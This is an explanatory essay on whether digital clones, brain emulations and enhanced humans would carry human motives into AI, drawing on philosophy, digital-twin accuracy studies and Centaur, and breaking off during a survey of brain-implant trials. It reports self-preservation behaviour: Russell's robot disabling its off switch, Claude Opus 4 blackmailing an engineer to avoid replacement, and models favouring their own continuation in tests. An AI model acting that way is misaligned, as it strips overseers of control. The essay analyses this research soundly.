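# Human enhancement, digital cloning and mind uploading as sources of AI with human-like motives

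## What would it mean for a machine to have human motives?

Engineers build most AI without anything like hunger, ambition or love. Three technologies start from a person instead. Digital cloning trains or prompts a model on someone's words, choices or recordings so that it responds as that person would. Human enhancement raises a living person's abilities by changing their biology or connecting a device to their brain. Mind uploading, which nobody has yet achieved, would scan a person's brain and run a computer model of it that keeps their memories and character.

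These technologies matter to AI safety because they could produce systems with human-like motives, and a system much more capable than people would get much of what it wanted. A copy of a human being might care about the things people care about, but it might also be vain, afraid of death or fond of power. Judging how likely any of this is requires a few terms, most of them borrowed from philosophy.

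### Agents, goals and motives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard account ties action to intention and explains intention by the agent's mental states. Suppose Ruth wants to stay alive, to be respected and to protect her young son. She pulls him back from the kerb because she wants him safe and believes a car is coming. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could act in this full sense, and Wong's *Interrogating artificial agency* (2024) sorts them into sceptics and believers. To predict a machine, it is enough to know that it reliably picks actions leading to some result. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) allows that a highly intelligent system could be so alien that nothing inside it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

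A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as Ruth wants her son to be safe. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Ruth checks the smoke alarm, but she would stop if alarms didn't make anyone safer. Many goals are both. Ruth wants to stay alive because her son needs her, but she would still want to if he were grown up and settled abroad. She wants respect partly because it gets her favours at work, but she also craves it from strangers she will never meet again. A rough test of whether a goal is final is to ask whether the agent would still want it if it didn't help to reach any further goal.

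A motive is the consideration on which an agent acts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls a motivating reason. Some things explain an action without being anybody's reason for it. If Ruth snaps at a colleague after a bad night, the lost sleep explains the outburst, but it is not her reason for snapping. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to motive even among people. The encyclopedia also describes a case from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which a nervous tennis player who does not want to double fault believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and becomes disposed to serve that way because of this belief.

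A machine would have human motives, in the sense relevant here, if it pursued survival, respect or a child's safety as final goals, roughly as Ruth does. Those motives would be inherited if the machine had them because someone copied it from Ruth.

### Intelligence does not settle what an agent wants

Bostrom argues that a being could be highly intelligent without wanting roughly what wise people want. He places all human minds in one small cluster within the space of possible minds, so the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill look far apart only because people compare them with other people. Even an intelligent alien would be a product of evolution, so it would not be surprising if it avoided injury, protected its offspring and worried about its reputation. Ruth's three wants are all on that list, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

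The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. There are small exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong, urgent desire to be unintelligent would probably not remain intelligent for long.

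Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if moral truths exist. A sufficiently intelligent agent would not necessarily discover them and feel moved by them, since it might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or have other desires strong enough to override them. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This indifference may well be irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom's defence works partly because it defines intelligence narrowly, and it shows only that such agents are possible. It leaves open how hard it would be to give a real system a particular goal, though Bostrom thought that an AI that only calculated digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values.

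If goals can vary this freely, prediction needs some other footing, and Bostrom offers three.

- **Design.** If engineers can reliably build a chosen goal into a system, the system will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If someone creates a digital mind directly from a human template, it may keep the template's motives, perhaps even after later enhancement. Bostrom urges caution here, because the copying, or the later running and enhancing of the copy, could easily corrupt them.
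- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever they ultimately want.

The last of these is the instrumental convergence thesis. The goals it covers are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Keeping one's final goals is the least obvious of these, and Ruth's case shows how it works. She would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her son, because she would then not look after him. This tendency has exceptions. In one that Bostrom gives, people who do not much like children sometimes decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake.

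*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) preserves a public online exchange in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, used a toy problem to show how a robot could have reason to prevent its own shutdown without fear, ambition or a survival instinct. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off first, with some probability *p*, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If delivered coffee is worth 1 and nothing else can go wrong, the expected reward is 1 − *p* for leaving the button alone and 1 for pressing it. Pressing is therefore better for any *p* above zero. If pressing reduces the reward by *c*, it is still better whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

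### A wish to survive can come from any of the three

Two robots might both back away when someone reaches for the off switch, but for different reasons. One, Stuart Russell's example, wants to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off. The other runs a faithful copy of a person's brain and does not want to die.

The third backs away because its designers built in an aversion to harm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has published a design of this kind for autonomous machines, with built-in equivalents of pain, hunger and fear. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* includes the passage, which also lists optional social drives, such as seeking human company, enjoying praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants developers to go further and give AI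 something like a mother's instinct to protect a child. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025), LeCun called this a simplified version of his own approach.

On an ordinary day, an observer could not tell the three robots apart. Changing the circumstances helps a little, because once the coffee has arrived or a second robot is ready to fetch it, the coffee robot has no further reason to resist being shut down, while the other two still do. This test can distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one, but not whether the final goal came from Ruth or from an engineer. It also fails for any machine whose task never ends, since that machine always has an instrumental reason to survive. And a clever enough agent might work out the test's purpose and adjust its behavior.

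### The argument that drives come from evolution

Some scientists think the worry about power-hungry machines confuses intelligence with motivation. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. A system that people design has no such history and could just as easily be selfless. On this view, fearing that clever machines will want to rule is like fearing that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will start carrying off cattle. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his claim that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

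LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), writing that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. They cite other intelligent animals, such as Asian elephants, whose females cooperate closely without clear hierarchies while the males fight over mates, and orangutans, which live largely alone regardless of sex. Dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which discusses AI research assistants that outdo scientists, LeCun still expects the scientists to remain in charge.

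Much of this is common ground. Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motivation is nearly the same as the orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom draws a much more pessimistic conclusion. The comparison with animals is weaker evidence because it covers only a few species of mammal, but it supports the modest claim that a highly intelligent mind can lack the desire to dominate.

The weak point is the step from "no built-in drive" to "no dangerous behaviour", which Russell challenged with the coffee robot. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun replied that the robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, and that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. Neither reply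 refutes the arithmetic. Zador was in effect saying that *c* is large, and LeCun that people will write a better objective. Russell pointed out that Facebook, by LeCun's own account, had maximised clicks and later stopped, which suggests that able people do deploy the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, concluded that the two sides disagreed about whether people can fix mismatches between a machine's objective and human values, which is a question about engineering and institutions and has little to do with evolution.

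So AI built from scratch, rather than copied from a brain or person, could behave in some of the ways that human drives make people behave. Of Ruth's three wants, survival is useful for almost any goal, and a good reputation is useful to an agent that has to deal with others, but protecting one particular child is useful only to an agent whose plans happen to depend on that child. The argument also applies to language models, even though they learn from human writing. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that a system can imitate people very well without being like them inside, and that powerful AI will act as if it wanted things because acting that way helps it succeed.

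Copies of humans are the real exception to Pinker's argument. The argument depends on the machine having no evolutionary past, and a faithful copy of a brain would inherit one. The copy would have whatever circuits make Ruth resent an insult, fear death and love her son. Besides this inherited fear of death, it would have the same instrumental reasons to survive as other agents.

### Three routes from a person to a machine

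Developers make a digital clone by training or prompting a model with material a person has produced, such as letters, interviews, recordings and answers to questions, until its responses resemble the person's. A clone of a woman named Ruth might write to her son in her style and give the advice she would have given. It is much less clear whether anything in the model corresponds to her caring about him, because the training rewards matching her output, and many different internal processes could produce that match.

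Human enhancement adds to Ruth's abilities without copying her, so her own brain still supplies the motives. The new abilities could come from a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both, or from biological changes such as genetic engineering. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom thought that improving human biological cognition first was perhaps the most attractive path to superintelligence, because more competent people would then oversee the transition. He did not expect enhanced brains to keep pace with machines. Once a connected machine does most of the thinking, it is hard to say whose goals are in control.

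Whole-brain emulation copies the mechanism itself. In the procedure that The Conversation article describes, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them under microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections, combine that map with models of how each type of neuron works, and run the result on a large computer. Researchers are far from doing this for a human. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), meaningful progress so far has been limited to small organisms such as worms and fruit flies.

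The word "emulation" has a precise sense here, which comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*. A simulation matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causal dynamics behind those results, at some suitable level of detail. Suppose the original has a state *x* that changes over time according to a rule *f*, with input *I*, and produces an output *O* through a function *g*:

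x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates the original if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same as the original's rule *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No model of a brain could meet this standard strictly, because brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that anything the model does is something the original might have done.

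This distinction matters a great deal for motives. A good simulation of Ruth would produce the words "I would do anything for him" for whatever reason its training left in place, while an emulation would produce them for Ruth's reason. Zanichelli and colleagues class a language model trained on someone's diary as a simulation, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make one up. A true emulation would draw on the stored memory, or report that there was none.

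Emulation also comes in degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model that shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species from one that reproduces a particular individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. A fear of death might well appear in the first kind, but love for one particular boy would require the second. They leave open whether either would be conscious. They also stress that builders could succeed without understanding how the whole brain works, if they knew its parts and the local rules by which those parts change. If so, someone could copy a motive without understanding it or even knowing it was there.

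Neuromorphic AI borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual. Computer engineers use the term more narrowly. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) uses "neuromorphic computing" for hardware that imitates the brain's electrical spikes, and "neuromorphic AI" for algorithms that run on such hardware. The broader sense is the relevant one for motives. A neuromorphic system might learn from reward much as a brain does and still contain nothing of Ruth's attachment to her son. Alex_Altair and plex, in *Neuromorphic AI*, rate it less safe than either alternative, because it has neither an emulation's close copy of human values nor the theoretical guarantees that a cleaner design might allow. In The Conversation, Bostrom predicted that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a distorted human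 mind.

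## Can a model trained on a person's words and choices take on that person's motives?

Digital cloning is the cheapest of the three routes. A two-hour interview and a commercial language model are enough to make a crude clone, and companies already sell them. Nobody can inspect a clone's motives directly, so researchers check whether it gives the same answers as the person. The better clones now do this fairly well on questions about attitudes, but they have so far done no better than a crude average at predicting choices that cost the chooser money, where motives ought to show.

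### How researchers make and test a clone

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) is the usual starting point. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and then their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. Participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on Americans' attitudes and circumstances), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. They repeated the measures two weeks later to show how consistent their own responses were.

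To make a clone, the researchers put a person's transcript, survey answers or both into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5. They withheld the person's answer to each test question and dropped questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. They also tried fine-tuning, which changes a model's internal parameters through further training. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' records and answers and tested it on other participants.

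| Basis for predicting survey answers | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer, given for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 95% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

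The right-hand column shows accuracy normalised by self-consistency, the figure researchers often quote. The 2024 version reported 85%. Normalising is reasonable, since a clone can't be expected to match answers that the person would change within a fortnight. But giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%, without any information about individuals. Only the range in raw accuracy from 59.3%, the score for that method, to 79.5%, people's own self-consistency, measures knowledge of individuals. The clone with both interview and survey answers covers about two thirds of that range, which is impressive, and the clone with demographic facts covers about a twentieth.

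### High accuracy without much individuality

Other tests have had less favourable results. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. Clones made from it, known in this literature as digital twins, reached 72% accuracy on withheld questions, or 88% after normalising. Peng, Gui and colleagues, a largely Columbia University team that includes Toubia, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and put the same questions to their clones (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025).

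Accuracy here means one minus the average gap between a person's answers and their clone's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The clones scored 0.748. Clones with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. So 500 answers about a person barely improved accuracy. The team also checked, for each outcome, whether people who answered higher than others had clones that did too. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect.

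Clones can score high on accuracy and low on correlation, or the reverse. Suppose nearly everyone answers 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. A clone that always answers 5 will be close to nearly everyone's answer but won't show who answers higher than whom. Peng and colleagues give an example in which correlation improves and accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Clones given demographic facts answer 3 for both, so each is wrong by one point. Clones given more information about each person answer 3 and 5, which are also wrong by one point each but put the two people in the right order.

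Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, give the clearest account of what is missing. They split every answer into four parts:

answer = item average + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The item average is the average answer people give to a question. The person signal is someone's tendency to answer high or low on all questions. The person-by-item signal is the stable part of an answer that is specific to this person and this question, which might reflect an unusually strong aversion to debt, for example. Noise is the part that changes when the person answers the same question again.

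Ahn and colleagues used Twin-2K-500 questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart, and estimated that 61.2% of the variation around item averages was stable. A perfect clone could therefore explain 61.2% of this variation, but the actual clones explained 5.3%. Most of the stable part (54.8 of the 61.2 points) was specific to how a particular person answered a particular question. The clones recovered about a tenth of that part, whereas people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

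The clones did contain some personal information. When the researchers swapped clones among participants in the Columbia data, the share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. Fine-tuning on human answers made the clones worse, even where it seemed to improve them. In the Columbia data, it widened the typical spread of their answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it also cut the recovered person-by-item signal by more than half, so the clones were less like the particular people they stood for.

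Two more studies from 2026 had similar results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that clones could reproduce the average result of an experiment while carrying little information about which people departed from it. Shuffling answers among people doesn't change the average, so a correct average is not evidence that each clone matches its person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that their answers mostly stayed close to what they would predict for people in general, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

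The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference between this result and the two thirds that Park and colleagues achieved. By their own count, the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions and give grounds for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. Ahn and colleagues similarly found that clones captured far more of the differences between individuals on policy questions than on other questions. The choice of model may matter too, although Peng and colleagues tried several newer ones without improvement. The best current clones are more than stereotypes. In a further test, Park and colleagues' richest clones agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, while demographic clones were much closer to the generic simulation. Overall, a clone does well when the record bears on the question,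 and otherwise tends to answer as people in general would.

### Choices with money at stake

The economic games are the most relevant to motives. In the dictator game, for instance, one player decides how much of a sum to share and the other has no say. Sharing costs the player money, so the choice is better evidence of generosity than a survey answer.

Here the interviews didn't make Park and colleagues' clones more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clones given the most information missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, and those given only demographic facts missed by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. When people made the choices again, their answers differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 and correlated with them at 0.90, so there was a stable individual pattern to find. Clones given survey answers tracked that pattern less closely than clones given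 only demographic facts. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

Part of the problem is that the clones chose too much like the calculating, self-interested agents in economics textbooks. Peng and colleagues found related distortions outside the games. Their clones were better informed than the originals, more inclined to think people fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare. These traits seem to come from the underlying model. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews capture the values people express but not how those values affect behaviour when incentives change.

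Five games are a small sample of a person's behavior, and better clones may soon predict people's choices in them well. So far, having people describe themselves for two hours has improved predictions of what they will say about religion, but not of whether they will share money.

### Centaur and the imitation of people in general

Another approach imitates the choices of people in general rather than those of one person. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. During training, they scored the model, which they named Centaur, only on its predictions of human responses, so it learned to predict what participants did rather than how experimenters write instructions.

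The team then tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. The measure was negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln *p* over all choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, unmodified Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's choice. Centaur also worked on tasks with new cover stories and on logical reasoning problems, a domain the team had excluded from the training data.

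In a test that came closer to action, the researchers let Centaur play a gambling task by itself, feeding its own choices back in. It earned about as much as people do. It also tried uncertain options to learn more about them roughly as often as people do, which many language models don't, and this behavior looks a little like curiosity from the outside.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubt that the model understands what it is doing. On four tasks they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted the original human choices better than the specialised models did, though less well than before. They conclude that it exploits statistical cues, such as people's habit of repeating or alternating responses. This criticism is a little unfair to a predictor, because the transcripts showed participants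 who plainly weren't pressing J every time, so a good forecaster should have ignored the order. But the result does show that Centaur isn't trying to do the task. Nothing in its training required it to share the participants' desire for points.

Other critics reach that conclusion more directly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks basic constraints on human thinking, that it behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that successful prediction isn't explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

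A follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), used a larger dataset from about 208,000 participants. It found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, consistently made models worse at predicting human choices, and more so in newer generations. This matters for clones because most of them run on such assistants. Adding participants' personal details made practically no difference to predictions about them, but the details were thin (such as age, education and questionnaire scores), so this is a weak test of clones made from long interviews. Centaur did well on new tasks, which suggests that the loss comes from what developers train for and that different training could avoid it.

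### The diary argument, and whether motives need less information

More data would presumably help, but the diary example from Zanichelli and colleagues suggests that it could never be enough. The diary is a function of the brain that wrote it, *d* = *h*(*b*), where *b* is the brain's full state. Many different brains would have written the same diary, so *d* cannot determine *b*. A model may match the writer on everything the diary covers and still be wrong about other things, as with the invented childhood memory.

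One of Park and colleagues' interviews holds about five kilobytes of information, at roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English text, while a human brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses. A lifetime of letters and messages would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it.

This argument seems right about whole brains, but predicting what someone wants doesn't require a whole brain, and motives may take far less information than memories. Nothing else about Ruth would let anyone guess her memory of a particular afternoon on a beach. But almost everybody wants to stay alive, so a model trained on human writing will predict that Ruth does too, even without any of her own words.

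Some evidence supports this reply. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the improvement over using demographic facts. The correlation with people's measured personality traits fell from 0.83 to 0.80. A model can therefore estimate broad temperament, at least as five personality scores describe it, from little text.

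The reply is much weaker when applied to the particular people and things someone cares about. In Ahn and colleagues' data, the stable signal specific to a person and a question was about 8.5 times as large as the person's general tendency. Ruth's love for one boy, or a grudge against one sister, is as arbitrary as a memory, so the clone will have it only if the record contains it.

A person's behaviour can also fit more than one motive, even when the record is long. Suppose Ruth gives to her son's school every year and notes it in her diary. Either kindness or a craving for respect would explain this. To tell them apart, one would need to see what she does when nobody will ever find out, and diaries seldom record that.

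Even complete information about a person's motives would not by itself give a model those motives. A good biographer may understand exactly what Ruth wanted without wanting any of it. A clone could likewise hold an accurate description of her motives and use it to answer questions without having them.

### Acting for someone over months

A questionnaire collects answers one at a time, so it doesn't test whether a model would pursue Ruth's ends. To do that, the model would have to notice, unprompted, that her son had stopped calling, decide that this mattered more than its current task, and still care about it months later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls Park and colleagues' result the strongest available evidence that a model can resemble a particular person, but notes that it covers only recorded answers. The study didn't include live conversation with judges, judges who knew the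 person well, or follow-up over time.

Peng and colleagues mention negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf as uses that make clones attractive. Their results suggest how a clone might go wrong over a long job. Suppose each of its *n* decisions differs from Ruth's by a random error of typical size *s*, plus a small constant bias *b* towards the underlying model's own tendencies. The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only as *s*√*n*, while the bias adds up to *bn*. If *b* is a tenth of *s*, the bias would be hard to detect in a single decision, but after a hundred decisions it matches the accumulated random error, and after that it exceeds it. Real decisions aren't independent, and Ruth might step in to correct the clone. Still, the distortions that Peng and colleagues measured were systematic, so they would tend to accumulate, and the clone would increasingly act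 for someone more trusting, better informed and more conventional than Ruth.

Clones of the dead have attracted more public attention, but they offer even less evidence about motives. In May 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting, showed an Arizona court a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him forgave his killer. His sister wrote the words, based on her judgement of what he would have wanted, and the technology supplied only his face and voice. A clone that composed its own messages would test the method, but the only good way to check the result is to compare it with the person's later answers, which is impossible once the person has died. Relatives can tell whether a message sounds like Pelkey, but it is harder for them to judge whether he would have forgiven the man, and a clone that sounds right may make them too confident of the answer.

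### Adding recordings of the brain

If words and choices don't reveal enough about a person's motives, one remedy is to record the brain activity behind them too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey by Patrick Mineault and colleagues of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, includes a proposal to fine-tune AI systems on brain data as well as behaviour. In Ruth's case, if kindness and the craving for respect produce the same donation through different brain activity, a recording might separate the two motives when the diary cannot.

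After Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only on people's choices, its internal activity better predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks. This is somewhat encouraging, because behaviour and brain activity evidently share enough structure for training on one to bring a model closer to the other. But it is still far from copying anyone's motives, because a model can predict a scan without working as the brain does.

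The recordings are also too coarse to distinguish individual neurons or single spikes when scanners or scalp electrodes cover a whole living human brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. Even detailed recordings often don't determine a model's parameters uniquely unless experimenters also intervene, for example by switching particular neurons on and off. Brain data would therefore narrow the range of minds that fit the evidence, and a clone trained on it would fall somewhere between a diary model and an emulation. We don't know how much closer its motives would be to Ruth's.

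### Human-like motives in ordinary language models

Even language models that nobody designed to resemble a particular person may have picked up human motives from the enormous amount of human writing they were trained on. The best-known evidence is a 2025 safety test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers gave the model information that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose the affair. The testers had designed the scenario to leave it only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement.

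A model could learn a fear of death from the many people who have written about theirs. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a careful version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that to predict text, a model must learn to simulate the people in it, including their goals. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the system behaves. They note that assistants sometimes write of "our ancestors" and sometimes express frustration, though they know of no part of Claude's training that directly encouraged that frustration. Their account also fits the finding that some features inside models are active when the model reads about secretive or sarcastic people, and that artificially boosting those features makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic.

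But the character need not be modelled on a human. When Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a phrase about a secret goal, the model continued with making paperclips, the stock example of an AI's misguided goal. Ordinary training would not give a model that goal, so it presumably came from writing about AI. Anthropic now explains the blackmail in the same way. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

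*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments behind that statement. The researchers considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or had failed to cover situations in which the model uses software tools, leaving it to rely on expectations from pretraining. Three findings support the second explanation.

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
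- Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about admirable AIs, none of them aimed at the test, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.
- Further reinforcement learning, which should have made things worse if it was the cause, improved them.

A system that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish, like the coffee robot, should resist no matter what the scenario calls it. The effect of the name therefore shows that this instrumental reasoning cannot fully explain the model's resistance, though it may have played a part, since some of the scenarios gave the model a strong goal that replacement would thwart. A batch of short stories also weakened whatever Claude had in place of a fear of death, whereas even many novels would probably not rid Ruth of hers.

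In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each version dilemmas with two options, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The version trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the version with most text about AI filtered out, 51% for the one with added stories and articles about badly behaved AIs, and 9% for the one with similar material added about well-behaved AIs.

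With two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% and 51% could reflect indifference as much as a wish to survive. Random choice is a less plausible explanation for the falls to 31% and 9%, which suggest that text about AI affects models' choices a good deal. The falls also count somewhat against the idea that models absorb self-preservation directly from human authors, because filtering left nearly all the ordinary human writing in place. The version with added good examples kept its advantage after later safety training, choosing the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary version. However, the version with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary version after the same safety training, which fits poorly with the other results.

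*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's judgement changes when its role is reversed. The model compares two AI systems twice using the same performance figures, once as the system facing replacement and once as the candidate to replace it. An impartial judge would recommend the same system both times, but models often favoured whichever system the prompt told them they were. As the incumbent they invented risks of changing over, and as the challenger they dismissed the same risks, especially when the difference in performance was under 2%. This resembles the way people defend their own departments at work, but the models' preference changed with the role they were assigned, as one would expect if the motive belongs to a character the model is playing.

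Researchers have not settled whether all of a model's motives belong to the characters it plays. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In the other, the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. The same uncertainty applies to a clone of Ruth, which is another character that a language model plays. If the operating-system view is right, a sufficiently good clone might have her motives, or at least something that worked like them, for as long as it ran. If the other view is right, the clone's love for Ruth's son would be part of a performance, and a questionnaire about him could not reveal the model's reason for performing.

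## Does joining or enhancing humans produce powerful agents with human motives?

A digital clone of Ruth may contain nothing that wants what she wants. That doubt doesn't arise if Ruth gets an implant, or if she grew from an embryo that doctors chose for its genes, because her motives then come from a living human brain. It is less clear whether those motives control whatever makes the result powerful.

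The answer depends on which of three technologies is used. With a brain-computer interface, the person supplies the goals and the machine may do much of the acting. With biological enhancement, the improved brain still supplies the goals and directs the actions. Some laboratories grow living neurons on chips to use as computers, where the experimenter supplies the goal.

### Reading from a brain and writing to it

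Most brain-computer interfaces in human trials read brain activity, using electrodes that pick up small voltages from neurons. These neurons are usually in the motor cortex, which plans and commands movement. When the user tries to move a hand or speak, software trained on earlier attempts turns the pattern of activity into a cursor movement, a letter or a sound. The device therefore picks up the attempted action but very little of the reason for it. If a paralysed woman tried to type her son's name, the software could get every letter right without detecting why she was writing to him.

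Interfaces that write to the brain pass current into its tissue, and some devices both read and write. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient whose implant stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer.

Writing to the brain matters more for motives, because stimulation can change what a person wants. In 2014 the psychiatrists Mantione, Figee and Denys described a man whose doctors had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. He developed a passion for the music of Johnny Cash, which faded whenever the stimulation stopped. This is a single case and the taste was harmless, but he seems to have enjoyed the songs for their own sake, so the device had in effect given him a small final goal.

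### Human trials in late 2026

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. Vance, in *The Merge*, reports that he wanted to play video games again and to help other people in his position, and that his only worry about the surgery was how much it would hurt his mother if something went wrong. He had all of these motives before he received the implant, which let him control a computer cursor.

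The main programmes are at very different stages.

- Neuralink threads fine electrodes into the cortex. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people have taken part in its studies and that in November 2026 US regulators approved its first pivotal trial, the late stage that can support an application to sell a device.
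- Synchron reaches the brain through the jugular vein and records through the wall of a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but limits the signal. According to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), ten people have received the first version. In November the company stopped enrolling people in the trial of its second version because of a problem with an internal lead.
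- Paradromics records from individual neurons and completed its first long-term human implant in June 2026. That participant now talks through synthesised speech, sends texts and makes phone calls.
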